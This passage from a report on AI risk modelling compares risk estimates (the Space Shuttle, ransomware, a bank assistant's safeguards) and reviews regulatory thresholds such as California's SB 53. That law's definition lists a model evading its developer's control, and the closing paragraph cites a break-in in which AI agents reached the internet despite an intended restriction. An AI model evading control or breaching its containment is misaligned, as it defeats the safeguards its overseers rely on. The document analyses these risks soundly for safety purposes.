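The Shuttle's record is more decisive because the estimates were so far apart. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of the Shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, or one expected loss in about 270 years of daily launches. Working engineers put it at about 1 in 100.

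Feynman also cited a count that anyone could check, in which 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 1 in 24. He thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100.

The loss of *Challenger* on the programme's 25th flight favoured the engineers' estimate over the managers' by a factor of almost 900, because a loss within 25 flights had a 22% chance under the engineers' estimate and a 0.025% chance under the managers'. In 1995, a formal NASA analysis combined the probabilities of many separate failures and estimated the risk of loss at about 1 in 130 per flight. NASA lost a second Shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, and the programme ended in 2011 with two losses in 135 flights.

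| Estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Managers, before 1986 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| Engineers, before 1986 | 1 in 100 | 1.4 |
| Formal analysis, 1995 | 1 in 130 | 1.0 |
| Flight record | 1 in 68 | 2 (actual) |

Two losses are compatible with any constant per-flight risk between about 1 in 560 and 1 in 19, so we can't tell from the record whether the engineers or the formal analysis came closer. The risk also wasn't constant. NASA's later review of the whole programme put it at roughly 1 in 10 for early flights and 1 in 90 for the last ones. At 1 in 10, NASA would have had only an 8% chance of completing the first 24 flights safely, so either it was lucky or its later estimate was too high.

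The Shuttle is therefore poor evidence that decomposition beats direct judgement, since the engineers' rough figure was about as good as the formal result. Decomposition was more useful for deciding what to fix. In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck modelled the heat-resistant tiles that protected the Shuttle on its return. They found that 15% of the tiles accounted for about 85% of the risk from tile failure, so NASA could concentrate its inspections on those. But *Columbia* was lost after insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and damaged a panel, not a tile, on the edge of its wing.

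### Testing parts of a model

Whole models of AI risk are hard to validate, so Jackson and colleagues propose testing parts of them. One method is a randomised trial, in which researchers could give some novice hackers unrestricted access to an AI model, give others none, and compare how well they do on a realistic task. The researchers would compare the results with the risk model's prediction before using them to update the risk model, since one already updated with the results would naturally match them.

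Trials are more practical when the predicted effect is large. In SaferAI's model of ransomware against small firms, current AI raises the chance of getting into a network from 60% to 66%. A trial would need about 1,000 independent attempts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. It would need only about 115 per group to detect the predicted rise to 77% with saturated AI. Trials are therefore better at catching large errors than at confirming small effects. They also test only whether people succeed at a task, so estimates of how many criminals would attempt an attack need other evidence, such as threat intelligence and logs of how people use AI models.

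Analysts can also test a model on past events, for example by giving it only data from before 2024 and comparing its predictions with later losses. Workshop participants warned that estimates of the damage from cyberattacks vary widely between sources. Whether a model passes this test could therefore depend on which source analysts use.

### Using several models

The workshop's participants favoured using several risk models rather than one, partly because analysts need different models for different decisions. They need a model that is accurate near a limit to determine whether a risk exceeds it, and a model that correctly represents how each safeguard interrupts an attack to choose between safeguards.

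People can also check a risk model by comparing it with others of the same risk. Jackson and colleagues argue that people can be more confident in the models if different assumptions lead to similar results. Where the results differ, comparing them helps identify which assumption matters most. Suppose one model of the bank's losses assumes a fixed number of attackers and another lets attackers respond to profit. If the first predicts $1 million a year and the second $5 million, the bank should study how attackers respond before it refines anything else.

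Agreement between two risk models is weaker evidence that they are right if both take their inputs from the same experts or benchmark scores, because errors in those inputs can make both models wrong.

Jackson and colleagues suggest borrowing Bayesian model averaging from weather forecasting, a method that gives more weight to models that have predicted well. Models of AI catastrophe lack the daily record of outcomes that weather models can be checked against, so any weights would come mainly from judgement. For now, publishing each model's result seems better than publishing only an average.

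### Comparing safeguards

Safeguards often affect more than one pathway, and their benefits overlap. In the bank's simulation, disclosures cost an average of $700,000 a year, fraudulent payments $375,000 and wrong advice about $58,000. Suppose the bank is considering three safeguards. An answer filter would halve disclosures. Removing the assistant's ability to start payments would eliminate the fraud pathway. A stricter identity check would reduce disclosures by 30% and fraud by 40%.

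| Safeguards | Expected annual saving | Remaining expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Answer filter | $350,000 | $783,000 |
| No payments | $375,000 | $758,000 |
| Identity check | $360,000 | $773,000 |
| Filter and identity check | $605,000 | $528,000 |
| Identity check and no payments | $585,000 | $548,000 |
| Filter and no payments | $725,000 | $408,000 |

The three measures are almost equally good on their own. The best pair is the filter and the ban on payments, because they act on different pathways, so neither reduces what the other can save. The identity check overlaps with both. The calculation assumes that the identity check stops the same share of disclosure attempts whether or not the filter is in place, and the bank could test this assumption.

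With a decomposition, an analyst can estimate each safeguard's effect on each pathway and then calculate the effect of any combination, although safeguards that interact still need extra estimates. Experts can also compare safeguards without a decomposition, as the biosecurity panel did when it estimated how far screening DNA orders and protecting AI models would reduce the risk of an epidemic. But they then have to judge each combination separately, and ten safeguards can be combined in 1,024 ways, counting the use of none.

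Customers may value being able to make payments through the assistant at far more than $375,000 a year, so the savings don't determine what the bank should buy.

### Thresholds in law

Some industries compare risk with a fixed limit. American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of one case of core damage in 10,000 reactor-years. Ziosi and colleagues note that in aviation the American regulator, rather than the companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Touzet and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for AI, in which developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the risk models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance.

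The European Union's code of practice doesn't go that far. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The code is voluntary, and companies can show that they comply with the AI Act in other ways. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission starts enforcing the underlying rules.

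Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign must identify the systemic risks from a model, analyse each one and decide whether the risks are acceptable before putting the model on the market. If they aren't, the company must add safeguards and assess the risks again. The analysis must include risk modelling with at least state-of-the-art methods, and an estimate of how likely and severe the harm would be. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the estimate can be a probability distribution, a matrix or a score, including a verbal score such as "moderate".

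Each company also writes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could both follow the code's procedure and accept very different levels of risk. The criteria must include a safety margin for uncertainty, for example about whether tests revealed everything the model can do. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies mostly use capability thresholds, apply them in different ways, and often leave out the margin.

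California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, specifies a size of harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things:

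- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Jackson and colleagues summarise the limits as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, which omits serious injuries and the requirement that the harm come from a single incident. The single-incident requirement matters for risk models. In SaferAI's small-firm model, saturated AI raises expected losses to about $560 million a year, but that total comes from hundreds of attacks costing about $1 million each. Even if the annual total passed $1 billion, no single attack would come close to the limit. Most of these attacks would probably fall outside the definition anyway, because the attackers are humans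 who use AI as a tool.

SB 53 doesn't specify how probable a "material" risk must be. An analyst who estimates a 0.01% annual chance of an incident that kills more than 50 people can't tell from the definition whether that is too high.

### What a lower bound can establish

Suppose a regulator did cap the annual chance of such an incident at 0.01%. As with the bank's $1 million limit, an estimate that leaves out pathways can show that the system exceeds the limit, provided the analyst hasn't overstated the listed pathways, but it can't show that the system is below it. If the listed pathways add up to 0.02%, the system exceeds the limit whatever the analyst left out. If they add up to 0.004%, missing pathways totaling more than 0.006% would put the true risk over the limit. Jackson and colleagues therefore consider upper-bound or worst-case estimates key to setting thresholds and assuring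 safety.

A safety margin doesn't fully solve the problem, because somebody has to guess how much risk the missing pathways add. If the regulator required the modelled risk to be at most half the limit, or 0.005%, the system with a modelled risk of 0.004% would pass, but the missing pathways could still put its actual risk above the limit.

Touzet and colleagues found that all five safety-critical industries they examined, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probabilities with deterministic requirements, which a design must meet whatever the estimated odds. A nuclear plant, for instance, must be able to cool its core after a major pipe break even if one of its safety systems also fails. It is difficult to prove that an AI system meets such a requirement because nobody can derive a model's behaviour from its design the way engineers can calculate the flow of cooling water.

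Developers can sometimes restrict the system around the model instead. If the bank's assistant has no connection to the payment system and no way of obtaining one, it can't start a fraudulent payment, however capable or easily deceived it is. The bank then needs to verify that the connection is missing, which is much easier than estimating how often criminals would succeed. The Hugging Face break-in shows why developers should test such restrictions, since OpenAI had meant to keep its agents off the internet.
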